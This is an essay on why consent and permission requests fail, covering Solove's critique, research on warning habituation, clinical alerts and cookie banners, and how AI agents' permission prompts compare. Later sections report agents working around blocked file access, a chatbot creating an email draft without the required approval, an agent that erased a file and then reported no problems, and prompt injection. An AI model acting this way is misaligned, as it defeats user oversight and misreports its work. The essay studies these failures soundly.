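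A person may not need to predict what her combined data could reveal if she can consent to uses of the data instead. If she forbids insurers to use it in setting her premiums, she doesn't have to guess which combination of facts would raise them, and her refusal covers inferences that nobody has yet thought of. Solove's own proposal to focus on later uses of data relies on much the same idea. Aggregation is therefore a strong argument against consent given one fact at a time, but a much weaker one against consent to broad categories of use.

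Broad categories have their own drawback, as a change in American video rental law shows. The Video Privacy Protection Act required a company to get a customer's consent for each video before disclosing that the customer had watched it. Netflix wanted to make sharing on social media easier and lobbied Congress, which amended the law to let one consent cover everything a person watches for two years. The legal scholar William McGeveran, whom Solove cites, objected that people think about the consequences when they decide whether to share a single film, but may forget about a film they would rather keep private when they give blanket consent.

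Narrow categories again produce too many requests, and wide ones cover things people did not have in mind. The insurance example also assumes that every company down the chain will respect a limit set by someone it has never dealt with. A customer can't enforce that limit herself, so regulators or courts would have to, which means consent by category still needs some of the substantive law that Solove wants.

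### Defaults and delegated choice

Solove's nudges and waivable rules are defaults, which settle the matter for people who do nothing and let others choose differently. They fall between hollow consent and prohibition, the two sides of his dilemma, but his argument against opt-in shows why they may fail. An opt-in rule is a default of "no", and companies get round it by refusing service to anyone who keeps it. Solove suggests lawmakers can adjust how easily the parties may bargain around a rule. But a rule that companies can hardly ever get people to waive is close to a ban, so lawmakers would still be choosing between hollow consent and prohibition, as a matter of degree.

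People could also delegate their choices. Earlier attempts to automate consent failed, including Do Not Track, a browser setting that sent websites a request not to track the user. Neither the United States nor the EU legally enforced it. California's privacy rules support a successor, the Global Privacy Control, which Solove thought in 2024 was too early to judge. His deeper objection was that, although software can easily refuse everything, weighing risks against benefits depends too much on the circumstances for a simple setting to handle.

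This objection has weakened now that language models can read a policy and consider a user's situation. *The Privacy Veil* (Kahana, 2026) proposes a legally recognised AI intermediary that would read policies, negotiate terms and check that companies comply. Xu and Li interviewed 12 people about privacy problems that span several platforms and explored designs for AI agents to manage them together (*From Fragmentation to Integration*, 2026).

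Such an agent could take over most of the reading. It might also help with aggregation, because software can record everything a person has disclosed, which is more than she could remember. It could not predict the results of algorithms that nobody has written yet, and it would have no more control than she does over a data broker that never asks for consent. She would also have to trust the agent. Kahana would address this by requiring the intermediary to register and imposing fiduciary duties, which oblige it to act in the user's interests.

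### Notices without consent

Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, accepts the case against consent but denies that it makes notices worthless. He suggests that "notice-and-waiver" would be a more accurate name for the system, because a person who consents usually waives some of her rights and takes responsibility for what follows. Consent therefore requires a deep understanding of the decision, but a notice that doesn't provide that understanding could still tell people something useful.

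Suppose a cloud storage service sends users' documents to another company for processing. A user who learned this might ask where they were going and who could read them, even if she did not know enough to sign away her rights. This partly answers Solove's objection to simple notices, since a few plain words may be an adequate warning even if they are a poor basis for waiving rights. Susser imagines such notices working alongside rules that ban the most harmful practices, much as food safety rules do, so that people who missed a notice would still have basic protection.

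People would still have to look at the notices, and the reading studies suggest few would. Susser's case is stronger for the indirect benefits, since consumer advocates can use notices on behalf of everyone else, and designers may take more care when they have to disclose what they build. Solove had made a similar point in 2013, noting that when American banks had to write privacy notices, many investigated for the first time how data moved around their organisations. He suggested that the greatest practical effect of self-management might be to inform companies about themselves.

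Separating notice from consent would also change who is responsible when something goes wrong. Corren (2023), in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets*, argues that consent shifts burdens from firms to individuals, who have to gather information, decide, and answer for bad results. If a notice did not count as part of an agreement, a company could not use it to shift those burdens.

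### From individual control to company duties

Solove has since moved further away from individual control. In 2013 he called self-management "laudable and necessary", in a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Problems with Managing Privacy by Asking and Giving Consent* (2013). By January 2026, he and the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog were writing that the individual control model had "failed spectacularly" in privacy law. In *Privacy as Contract?*, they also reject treating privacy notices as binding contracts. They argue that consumer contract law has the same fictions of consent and would give companies still more power over their customers.

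Solove (2026), in *How to Maintain Our Privacy in the AI Age*, argues for making companies accountable, as regulators do with makers of food and drugs. Under his proposals, as listed in Schneier on Security's *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era* (2026), companies would collect as little data as possible and owe fiduciary duties. They would be liable for negligent or reckless design and for algorithms that cause harm, and several groups of stakeholders would review new technologies.

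These duties avoid much of the consent dilemma because they restrict companies rather than the people whose data the companies hold. The woman with bulimia could still publish her story. But strict limits on collecting data would rule out some bargains that people want, such as the shop's 10 percent discount in return for tracking, and lawmakers would have to decide which to forbid.

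## How repeated requests wear down attention

Solove claims that consent becomes less reliable as requests multiply. Testing this requires observing the same people over many requests, but most studies of unread notices observed each person only once. Better evidence comes from computer security, where researchers have shown people the same kind of warning repeatedly over days or weeks, and from medicine, where record systems interrupt doctors with alerts all day.

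The first time a person sees a dialog, she reads it and picks a button. By the tenth time, she recognises the box by its shape and knows which button closes it. By the hundredth, she may press that button before reading the text. This habit saves time and does no harm while the text stays the same, but when it changes, she may respond to a request she hasn't read.

### Three causes of inattention

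Besides mental tiredness and habituation, this inattention can come from a decision that the requests aren't worth reading, because the person has learned from experience that they are nearly always harmless.

Researchers can tell these causes apart because they respond to different things. A night's sleep should cure tiredness and partly reverse habituation, but it would not change what a person believes about the requests. Varying how the requests look should help only with habituation. A request that turned out badly would change the person's beliefs but would not make them less tired.

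The belief that requests are harmless can be quite reasonable. Suppose a person has read n requests and found them all harmless. Under the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating chances from limited experience, the chance that the next one is harmful is

1 / (n + 2)

Suppose also that reading a request takes 12 seconds, or 10 cents of her time at $30 an hour, that reading always reveals whether a request is harmful, and that approving a harmful one would cost her $10. Reading is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is above 1 in 100, so she should stop after 98 harmless requests. If approving a harmful request would cost her $10,000, she should keep reading until she has seen almost 100,000 harmless ones.

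The rule works only if the requests are alike and she would notice any harm, and both conditions may fail. She learns little about a request to delete a folder from a hundred harmless requests to open one. And if the harm from giving up her data takes years to appear, she will count harmful requests as harmless and become more confident with each mistake.

### Security warnings in the scanner and on the phone

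Habituation begins very early. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they viewed security warnings. The response in the visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure and fell further with more exposures. Two warnings are too few to tire anyone or to give them much evidence about whether warnings matter.

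In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured how the attention of 15 people declined over five consecutive days by scanning their brains and tracking their eyes. The participants saw 40 different warnings four times each every day and rated how severe each one was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed in appearance. Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

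To control for tiredness, Vance and colleagues also showed participants 20 new pictures of ordinary software each day, scattered among the repeated images. A tired or bored person should respond less to everything, including pictures she has never seen, so the new pictures served as a baseline. The response to repeated warnings still fell relative to that baseline.

Brain scans are worse at separating habituation from prediction. In an appendix, Vance and colleagues give two explanations for why the brain responds less to a repeated image. In one, the nerve cells that respond to the image need time to recover. In the other, the brain estimates how likely the image is to appear and responds less if the image was expected. Recent research suggests that both contribute. Even the second explanation concerns what a person expects to see, which is different from judging that it is safe.

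Vance and colleagues ran a field experiment with 102 students to find out whether less attention led to worse decisions. For three weeks, the students used an Android app store that the researchers had secretly built. Every weekday they had to install and rank three apps, and before each installation they saw a list of the permissions the app requested. Some lists included one of four risky permissions, such as deleting the user's photos or recording sound at any time. The students had been told not to install apps that requested these permissions, and they had passed a quiz on which permissions were risky. They refused 87 percent of the risky apps at the start but only 64 percent by the end.

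Each warning made only a tiny difference. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, the odds that a student would refuse a risky app fell by about 2.7 percent with each warning she had already seen, if the warnings always looked the same. The odds began at about 8 to 1. After 71 warnings, the average number over the three weeks, they would be

8.0 × e^(−0.027 × 71) ≈ 1.2

or only slightly better than even. Students saw about five warnings a day, which is hardly enough to exhaust anyone.

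The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much of the decline was due to habituation. For 47 of the students, the warning changed its appearance each time. They still refused 76 percent of risky apps at the end, compared with 55 percent among students whose warning always looked the same. Both groups could learn equally well that ignoring the warnings had no bad consequences, because the researchers had checked that the apps were safe. That lesson therefore cannot easily explain the gap of 21 percentage points, though it may explain some of the 11-point fall among students who saw the changing warnings.

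The exact percentages may not apply to other people. The participants were students working for course credit and up to $40, and another 32 dropped out within the first week. The students also had a reason to ignore the warnings, since refusing an app meant finding another to rank. That incentive makes the experiment more realistic, because people who install apps or use agents also want to finish what they were doing.

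Repetition also makes people miss changes in the text. Vance and colleagues describe an experiment by Cristian Bravo-Lillo and others, who showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14 percent noticed immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more frequently cut the share who noticed to about a third. The programmer in the earlier example faces a similar situation when the agent asks to delete the wrong folder in the same box it has just used to ask to run some tests.

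Habit, a related process, affects what people do rather than what they notice. A habit is a learned action that a familiar cue triggers automatically. *Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits* (2020) reports an experiment that placed notification-like dialogs on people's own phones and asked them to clear each one by picking a particular image. Participants answered an average of 130 dialogs in each phase of the study. They became faster and more accurate as the habit formed, and lost the whole gain when the researchers disrupted it. Habits are therefore useful when the right answer is always the same. The right answer to permission requests is nearly always the same, so people can easily form a habit of giving it.

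### Ignoring a dialog on first sight

People may ignore a security warning they have never seen before because it looks like a notification they see often. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which people dealt with a frequent non-security notification and then saw a single security warning. People who had habituated to the notification paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to heed it. The effect was stronger when the two looked alike, which points to habituation rather than fatigue, because a tired person should neglect the warning whether or not it resembles the notification. A second paper, also called *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), adds two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. It found that the effect was weaker when warnings looked different from notifications or required a different kind of response.

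An older field experiment suggests that the same thing happens with consent. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell varied the wording and design of a consent dialog shown to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were more likely to agree the more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement. Polite requests, and buttons that made the decision sound voluntary, reduced agreement, although social psychologists had found that politeness usually helps. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of compulsory licence agreements had trained people to accept anything that looked like one. They also found that more than half of the users spent less than eight seconds on the dialog (quoted in Jeff Sauro, *Do Users Read License Agreements?*).

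These users had chosen to install a privacy tool, so they were probably more careful than most people. Habituation could explain their answers, but some of those who refused may instead have noticed that the button's wording made the choice sound voluntary and realized they could say no. The speed of the answers supports Böhme and Köpsell's habituation explanation, at least for the majority, who answered too quickly to have read the whole notice.

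### Alerts in the clinic

Doctors and nurses face some of the most persistent permission-like dialogs of any profession. Their record systems warn them about drug interactions and remind them of overdue tests, and they can usually override an alert with a click. Ignoring the wrong alert could kill a patient, so the way clinicians respond to alerts is a good test of whether high stakes are enough to keep people attentive.

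Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians to compare two explanations for why clinicians override alerts. One was cognitive overload, from too much work, complicated work or the effort of sorting useful alerts from useless ones. The other was desensitisation, in which people respond less and less to a repeated alert.

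The results supported part of the overload explanation. Clinicians were about 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received in the same visit. If that rate held, three extra reminders would cut acceptance to about a third of its original level. Acceptance also fell by about 10 percent for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. But clinicians with more patients and visits did not accept fewer alerts, although one would expect them to if they were simply tired. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders also did not decline over time, although desensitisation should have lowered it.

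This may be compatible with Vance and colleagues' findings, because the two studies measured different things. Vance and colleagues tracked attention to images and refusals of apps that the students knew to be risky. Ancker and colleagues had only records of what clinicians accepted. A clinician who overrides a repeated alert about a drug that her patient has taken safely for a year may have read it and made the right decision. Patients who trigger many reminders in one visit also tend to be sicker, so their doctors may have more urgent things to do. Clinicians' reasonable judgments about which alerts are useful therefore explain the clinical data at least as well as habituation does.

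Interviews with hospital staff also suggest that people can discount alerts without being tired of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one participant said of a system's poor alerts, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved". Others described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared at the wrong moment, such as when they opened a patient's chart for another reason.

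The number of alerts may still matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review of the research, cites a British study of nurses. Those who received more than 20 alerts in a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. But the nurses described their own vigilance at a single point in time, and a busy ward could both produce more alerts and exhaust its nurses. The review treats alert fatigue as a single phenomenon, which makes it hard to choose a remedy, because nurses who got more rest might still dismiss useless alerts.

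### Cookie banners

Cookie banners have made express consent a daily routine for most Europeans. They are the largest example of repeated requests for consent, and researchers have measured how people respond to them on real websites.

Utz and colleagues, in *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), varied the consent banner on a German shopping site over four months and recorded what 82,890 visitors did. Visitors were more likely to respond to a banner in the lower left of the screen than to the same banner elsewhere. They were also more willing to accept tracking when the choice was yes or no than when they had to decide on each category or company. When a banner listed the purposes separately and left every box unticked, as the GDPR requires, fewer than 1 in 1,000 visitors agreed to every purpose.

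In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomised the banners people saw in a field experiment and found what looks like the opposite result. Without any manipulative design, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. When an option took extra clicks to reach, people shifted strongly towards the easier ones. The number of clicks probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Accepting everything took one click in the later experiment, whereas visitors to the German site had to tick several boxes, and hardly anyone did.

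In a smaller experiment, Gerber, Stöver and colleagues tried to interrupt people's automatic responses to cookie notices with coloured highlighting, a cue about what other people do, or a timer. None of these had a statistically significant effect on which buttons the 167 participants clicked, but changing the default settings reduced how much tracking they accepted. People seem to have pressed their usual button, so the default determined what they agreed to.

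Gerber and colleagues divided only 167 people among several designs, so they could have missed a modest effect. None of these studies followed the same people from their first banner to their hundredth. They show that people now respond more to a banner's position and the effort it requires than to its content, but they can't distinguish people worn down by repeated banners from people who always wanted to get rid of them quickly.

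### When harmful requests are rare

Even a fresh and attentive person tends to miss things that seldom occur. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), using a task that resembled screening luggage, in which people looked for tools in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 percent of the tools. They missed 16 percent when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

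If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a reviewer who misses 7 percent of the harmful ones will approve fewer than one on average, while a reviewer who misses 30 percent will approve three. An agent that makes fewer dangerous requests could get a larger share of them past its user, although the number approved would normally still fall because there would be fewer to miss.

Part of the effect comes from a sensible adjustment. According to signal detection theory, which describes how to make decisions from uncertain evidence, a person who wants to keep the cost of mistakes as low as possible should report a target only if the evidence favours it by a ratio greater than

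((1 − π) / π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where π is the share of cases that contain a target. If both mistakes are equally costly, the required ratio is 1 when half the cases contain a target and 99 when one in a hundred does. A faint suspicion that would justify an alarm in the first situation should be ignored in the second. But if a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold returns to 1. People therefore go wrong if they adjust to how rare a danger is without allowing for how bad it would be.

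Some of the misses are hasty keypresses. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reproduced the effect and then let people correct their previous answer. Most of the extra misses disappeared, which suggested that people had got used to pressing "no" and often noticed the target a moment too late. Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe responded in 2009 with harder searches, in which people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers. Wolfe and other colleagues later found the effect in newly trained airport screeners, so it is not limited to students in laboratories.

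The effect could be weaker or stronger for permission requests than for luggage. A request describes the agent's proposed action, so the user does not have to search a cluttered image for a shape. But a dangerous command may differ from a safe one by a single character. Fleck and Mitroff's correction also works only if there is time for it, and a user who approves the wrong deletion may notice the mistake too late to undo it.

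### Warnings that people heeded

The strongest evidence that warnings can work comes from web browsers. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* reports how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Mozilla Firefox and Google Chrome in the spring and early summer of 2013. The warnings covered sites that install malicious software, phishing sites that trick people into giving up passwords, and SSL errors, which occur when the browser cannot confirm a site's identity. People could leave the site or click through the warning.

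| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. Earlier laboratory studies had found that people heeded warnings much less often, partly because the studies tested older designs and partly because participants felt safe in a laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt studied people browsing for their own purposes, but only those who had agreed to share their data. The Firefox figure for SSL errors rests on about 11,000 warnings shown to users of test versions.

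The accuracy of warnings probably mattered more than their number in determining which kinds people heeded. The numbers differed too little to explain the gap. Chrome installations that showed any malware warnings averaged about three during the five-week study, and those that showed any SSL warnings averaged about four. But nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas site owners' setup mistakes often triggered SSL warnings. An earlier study cited by Akhawe and Felt found false SSL warnings on 20 percent of the thousand most popular sites that used SSL. People who had clicked through such warnings without harm had good reason to doubt the next one.

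Design and circumstances mattered too. Firefox users clicked through SSL warnings less than half as often as Chrome users. Firefox's warning had a picture of a policeman and called the connection untrusted. Chrome also completely blocked access to some important sites with SSL errors, which removed warnings that people would probably have heeded and could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. The number of clicks needed to dismiss a warning seems to have made little difference. Chrome users dismissed malware warnings more often than Firefox users, even though doing so took two clicks in Chrome and only one in Firefox.

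Firefox also saved people's decisions by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one site because of a warning but clicks through the warning on another site, which she visits nine times. Firefox would show her two warnings and record a click-through rate of 50 percent, while Chrome would show her ten and record 90 percent. She makes the same two decisions in both browsers, so a high approval rate may partly reflect how often a program repeats its requests.

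Akhawe and Felt's data on browser warnings show signs of both thought and fatigue. Among people who clicked through Chrome's SSL warning, 47 percent did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47 percent of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. People clicked through 82 percent of warnings for the most common SSL error, in which the browser does not trust the organisation vouching for a site, but only 57 percent of warnings about expired certificates. They also clicked through the common type faster. Akhawe and Felt attribute this to warning fatigue. But a site with an untrusted certificate triggers the same warning on every visit, whereas an expired certificate often appears on a site that used to work, so people may have sensibly been more cautious about a warning they didn't expect.

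More expert users were not always more careful. Linux users clicked through 18 percent of Firefox's malware warnings, compared with 7 percent for Windows users, which makes some sense because little malicious software targets Linux. But they also clicked through 35 percent of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9 percent for Windows users, even though Linux offers no special protection against phishing. Linux users may have assumed that their lower risk from malware extended to phishing.

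Android's permission lists had few of the advantages of browser warnings. At the time, Android showed people a list of an app's permissions before they installed it, whether or not the app seemed suspicious. *Android Permissions* (2012), by Adrienne Porter Felt and other colleagues, surveyed 308 users online and observed another 25 in a lab. In both groups, only 17 percent paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3 percent of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant, so even if they had read the list, many people would have struggled to make a good decision.

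## How an agent's request differs from a privacy notice

Through its lists, Android asked people to approve everything an app might ever do before they had used it. An AI agent asks during a task for permission to take its next action. Most makers of agents use this approach. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found permission prompts in 15 of the 21 deployed agent systems whose public documentation they reviewed. Researchers propose this approach less often. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, nearly all from research papers, and found that only three rely on users to judge actions as they come up, while 12 try to reduce the work of setting permissions.

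### What happens when an agent asks

The language model inside an agent only writes out a proposed action, such as running a command or sending an email. The ordinary software around it then carries the action out, blocks it or asks the user. Some products ask before nearly every command. Others keep the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and ask only when an action would reach outside it. A product may also ask when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns, or when the user has written a rule that requires it to ask. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared the default settings of six coding agents. Three ask before changing a file in the user's project, and the other three make the change without asking.

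A permission prompt may contain very little. Wang and colleagues found products that ask whether to allow an action without giving any further context. Coding agents usually show the command they want to run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows exactly which lines of a file would change, and Devin, another coding agent, presents a plan for approval before it starts work. But these fuller displays accompany less common kinds of request, and most prompts people see consist of a one-line command.

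Every prompt lets the user approve or refuse an action, and many also offer an "always allow" option. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets her edit the action before approving it. A one-time approval covers only that action, so the same request may appear again a minute later. Choosing "always allow" creates a standing rule, which permits a whole class of actions in advance. The rule may last for the session or indefinitely, depending on the product.

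A standing rule can cover far more than the user intended. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wants to email a brochure to a customer. If the user chooses "always allow", the permission applies to the email tool, so the agent may then send any attachment to anyone. Some products let the user limit such a rule to one project folder, but this restricts only where the agent must be working when it uses the tool. A file search allowed for the sales folder can still look through the rest of the computer. Claude Code and the code editor Cursor allow narrower rules for their built-in tools, but not for outside tools that users connect.

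Taking a permission back can be harder than giving it. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change permissions later. Most of the commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tested did allow this. But in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder once a user had granted it. A new session started without that access, but the old session kept it and could use it again if the user went back.

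After a refusal, the agent may stop, ask what the user would prefer, or look for another way to get the same result. Zhong and colleagues collected reports in which the software blocked one route to a file and the agent took another. A user who refuses a command may want the agent to leave the file alone, but an ordinary "no" covers only that command. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115 about how they handle permission requests, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Let the Agent Do It?* that prompts distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach.

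Sometimes an agent acts without showing a prompt. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "needs approval" for creating email drafts, and it created one without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote web browser, had no permission settings. It opened the researchers' Gmail account without asking, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode needed approval to do so. Wang and colleagues relied on documentation, so their count of 15 products that offer prompts doesn't measure how reliably the prompts appear.

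### Length and number

A typical privacy policy takes ten minutes to read, while most permission prompts take seconds. If the time spent reading a prompt is worth 10 cents, instead of the $5 in the earlier example of a notice, reading becomes worthwhile when the risk is a fiftieth as large.

A large number of prompts can cancel this advantage. Wang and colleagues estimate that one task, such as reorganising the code that logs users in, can trigger dozens of prompts in Claude Code. According to Zhong and colleagues, some users switch prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. At 12 seconds each, 200 prompts would take 40 minutes, as long as McDonald and Cranor estimate the average user would need to read privacy policies each day.

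Those 40 minutes are also spread over 200 interruptions, and the agent waits during each one. A user who goes to lunch may return to find that it stopped after two minutes to ask about a folder. Unlike a privacy notice, a prompt needs an answer if she wants the work finished. Silence therefore never counts as agreement, and in this respect a permission prompt is closer to the EU's express consent than to American notice-and-choice, although she can still click without reading.

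Wang and colleagues think permission prompts turn users into "OK-button machines". They compare the prompts to browser SSL warnings, which they say people click through more than 90 percent of the time. Akhawe and Felt found much lower rates in field data, and people mostly heeded the more accurate kinds of warning. Most permission prompts, however, concern actions the user should approve, so users have less reason to keep reading them.

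### Clarity

A privacy notice describes in general terms what a company may do with many kinds of data over many years. An agent's permission request usually concerns one action that is about to happen, such as charging 240 euros to a card, so the user doesn't have to guess what a phrase like "improving our services" might involve.

Technical commands lose much of this advantage, because a command can be precise without being clear. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which runs a script called setup.py. It looks routine, but it will do whatever the script contains. A command to build a program can be just as opaque. If one of the program's components is malicious, the build may read the user's login keys without any sign of this in the prompt.

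Longer commands aren't necessarily more informative. In another of their examples, a user told OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. It also included an option to stop being asked about the editing command, which can change other files too. Solove's objection to notices also applies here, since a short request leaves out what matters and a long one makes it hard to find.

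The agent also words its own request, composing it on the spot, whereas a company's lawyers write a privacy notice once and the FTC can hold the company to it. If the agent has misunderstood the task, its explanation will probably contain the same misunderstanding. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop at which 30 experts discussed the risks of agents. They warn that an agent may present a "confident narrative" that encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgment too readily. The experts were forecasting this effect and had not measured it, but agents do give false assurances. One agent in Zhong and colleagues' collection erased a file and immediately afterwards reported that no problems had occurred.

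If a prompt shows the command as well as the explanation, a user who can read the command can check one against the other. Salerno and colleagues' participants were software practitioners, and even they were often unsure what their agents did with data behind the scenes. Someone who uses an agent to tidy her photo collection is much less likely to spot a mistake.

### Harmless steps that add up

Prompts deal with actions one at a time, so they share the weakness that Solove identified, in his aggregation argument, in consent to each disclosure. In Li and colleagues' example, the agent that emailed the brochure also searches the user's files for prices. Later it searches her whole home folder, compresses a sensitive file it finds there and emails it to an outsider. Searching, compressing and emailing are all ordinary office tasks, so she could approve each step separately without ever seeing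 a request to send a private file to a stranger.

Li and colleagues constructed this example, so it isn't evidence of how often such chains occur. The problem is also easier to address for agents than for privacy notices. All the steps pass through one agent, often within an hour, so a user or a program could review them. Disclosures under privacy notices go to hundreds of companies over many years, and no single record covers them all.

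### When the harm appears

Harm from giving up data can take years to appear, but people usually notice a deleted folder much sooner. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports that recorded when the user became aware of the harm, 83 percent of users noticed immediately, 10 percent noticed later and 8 percent had not noticed at all.

The first figure is probably too high for agents in general, because people seldom report harm they haven't noticed. The unnoticed cases in the collection came from security researchers and typically involved an agent leaking passwords or keys. Requests to send data elsewhere therefore have much the same problem as privacy notices.

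Noticing damage quickly helps a user judge the next request, but she may not be able to repair it. In 40 percent of the reports where the outcome was known, the user could not fully recover what she had lost. In another 31 percent, the damage was easy to fix, often because the project kept earlier versions of its files. A prompt to change a file may look the same whether or not the file has a saved copy, although without one a mistake would be permanent.

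### What a refusal costs

Someone who refuses a privacy notice often has to give up the service. A user who refuses one of an agent's actions normally loses much less, since she keeps the agent and can suggest another method or do that step herself. If an AI travel agent asks to send her passport number to an unfamiliar booking site, she can say no and still make the trip. This is probably the clearest advantage of prompts over notices, because reading a prompt can change what happens.

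But refusing a request still slows down a user who handed over the task to save time. A user who doesn't understand a command also can't tell whether the agent needs to run it. Refusing is even less attractive with some coding agents, which ask to rerun a command outside the sandbox when it fails inside. The user can then either approve the riskier run or accept that this step has failed.

### Whose interests the request serves

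A company that posts a privacy notice usually wants the data for itself, and it benefits when people agree without thinking. An agent's request is supposed to serve the user. For example, an agent asked to book a trip might request permission to search the user's email for an invitation that gives the date. The agent's maker has less reason to trick the user into approving that search than an advertising company has to trick people into accepting cookies.

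This difference may not last. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies have begun to put advertisements in their products, and that some AI services pass information about conversations to outside trackers. It also describes a booking in which the user's agent hands the work to a travel company's agent, which passes the user's name and dates to a hotel's agent and a booking system. The user typically knows only about the first agent. Her permission to "book the trip" may then release her data to companies whose interests differ from hers, much as accepting a website's notice does.

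A privacy notice comes from a party whose motives the reader can guess, but a hijacked agent's request for permission may not serve even its maker's interests. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The resulting permission request looks like any other.

### Three conditions for valid consent

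The legal scholars Richards and Hartzog (2019), in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, argue that the law should keep consent but relies on it too much. They judge consent against the ideal of a knowing and voluntary agreement between parties with equal bargaining power. Most digital consent falls short because people do not understand what they accept (unwitting consent), have no real choice (coerced consent) or lack the capacity to consent (incapacitated consent). An agent's permission prompts reduce the coercion but do much less to help people understand what they accept.

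Richards and Hartzog argue that consent is most valid under three conditions:

- People have to choose infrequently.
- They can easily imagine the harm that might result.
- They have reason to take each choice seriously.

The further a request is from meeting these conditions, the more suspect the consent is. Richards and Hartzog developed the test for consumer privacy, but they expected it to be useful in other areas of law, and it applies well to agents.

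A coding agent that asks about every command fails the first condition badly and meets the second only some of the time. A programmer can easily imagine what would happen if the agent deleted the wrong folder, but "python3 setup.py" doesn't suggest any particular harm. Whether the agent meets the third condition depends on where the programmer is working, since she has little to lose when trying out an idea on a spare machine and a lot to lose when working on a live customer database. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners look more closely when the task matters more or an action could have worse consequences.

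Suppose that one request in 5,000 is harmful and would cost the programmer $200 worth of work. Each request then carries an expected loss of

$200 / 5,000 = 4 cents

which is less than the 10 cents it costs to read. If the loss would be $10,000, the expected loss is $2 and she should read every request. Her difficulty is that both kinds arrive in the same box, and she may have to read a request to find out which kind it is.

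A shopping agent does better if it asks only before it pays. Most people don't buy things dozens of times an hour, everyone can picture losing $240, and the money is the user's own. If one in 50 proposed $240 purchases is a mistake that would waste the whole amount, reading each prompt saves the user an average of $4.80 for a few seconds' work. This is close to what Richards and Hartzog have in mind.

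But the payment prompt covers only the last decision. It shows the user what she will pay, but not whether the agent overlooked a better offer or preferred a seller that advertises with the agent's maker. The agent may also have given the shop her address and accepted its privacy policy for her to reach the checkout. The payment prompt would leave her as uninformed about that policy as if she had clicked through it herself. If the agent asked about these steps too, she would face more requests about less vivid harms, more like the requests a coding agent makes.

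The first two conditions can also conflict. A shopper could avoid most prompts by letting the agent spend up to $500 a month as it saw fit. She would choose only once, but would find it harder to picture what might go wrong.

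## What users do when agents ask

Many programmers have given their coding agents broad permissions to get fewer prompts. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which can see how people use Claude Code. It published most of them while explaining why it wanted to replace permission prompts with an automated reviewer, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly.

### How often users say yes

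In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent. Anthropic inferred that many users click by reflex, because they rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3 percent of individual requests. Users may have become less careful between the two reports, but the model may also have improved and proposed fewer bad actions. Anthropic does not explain whether it counted prompts the same way both times.

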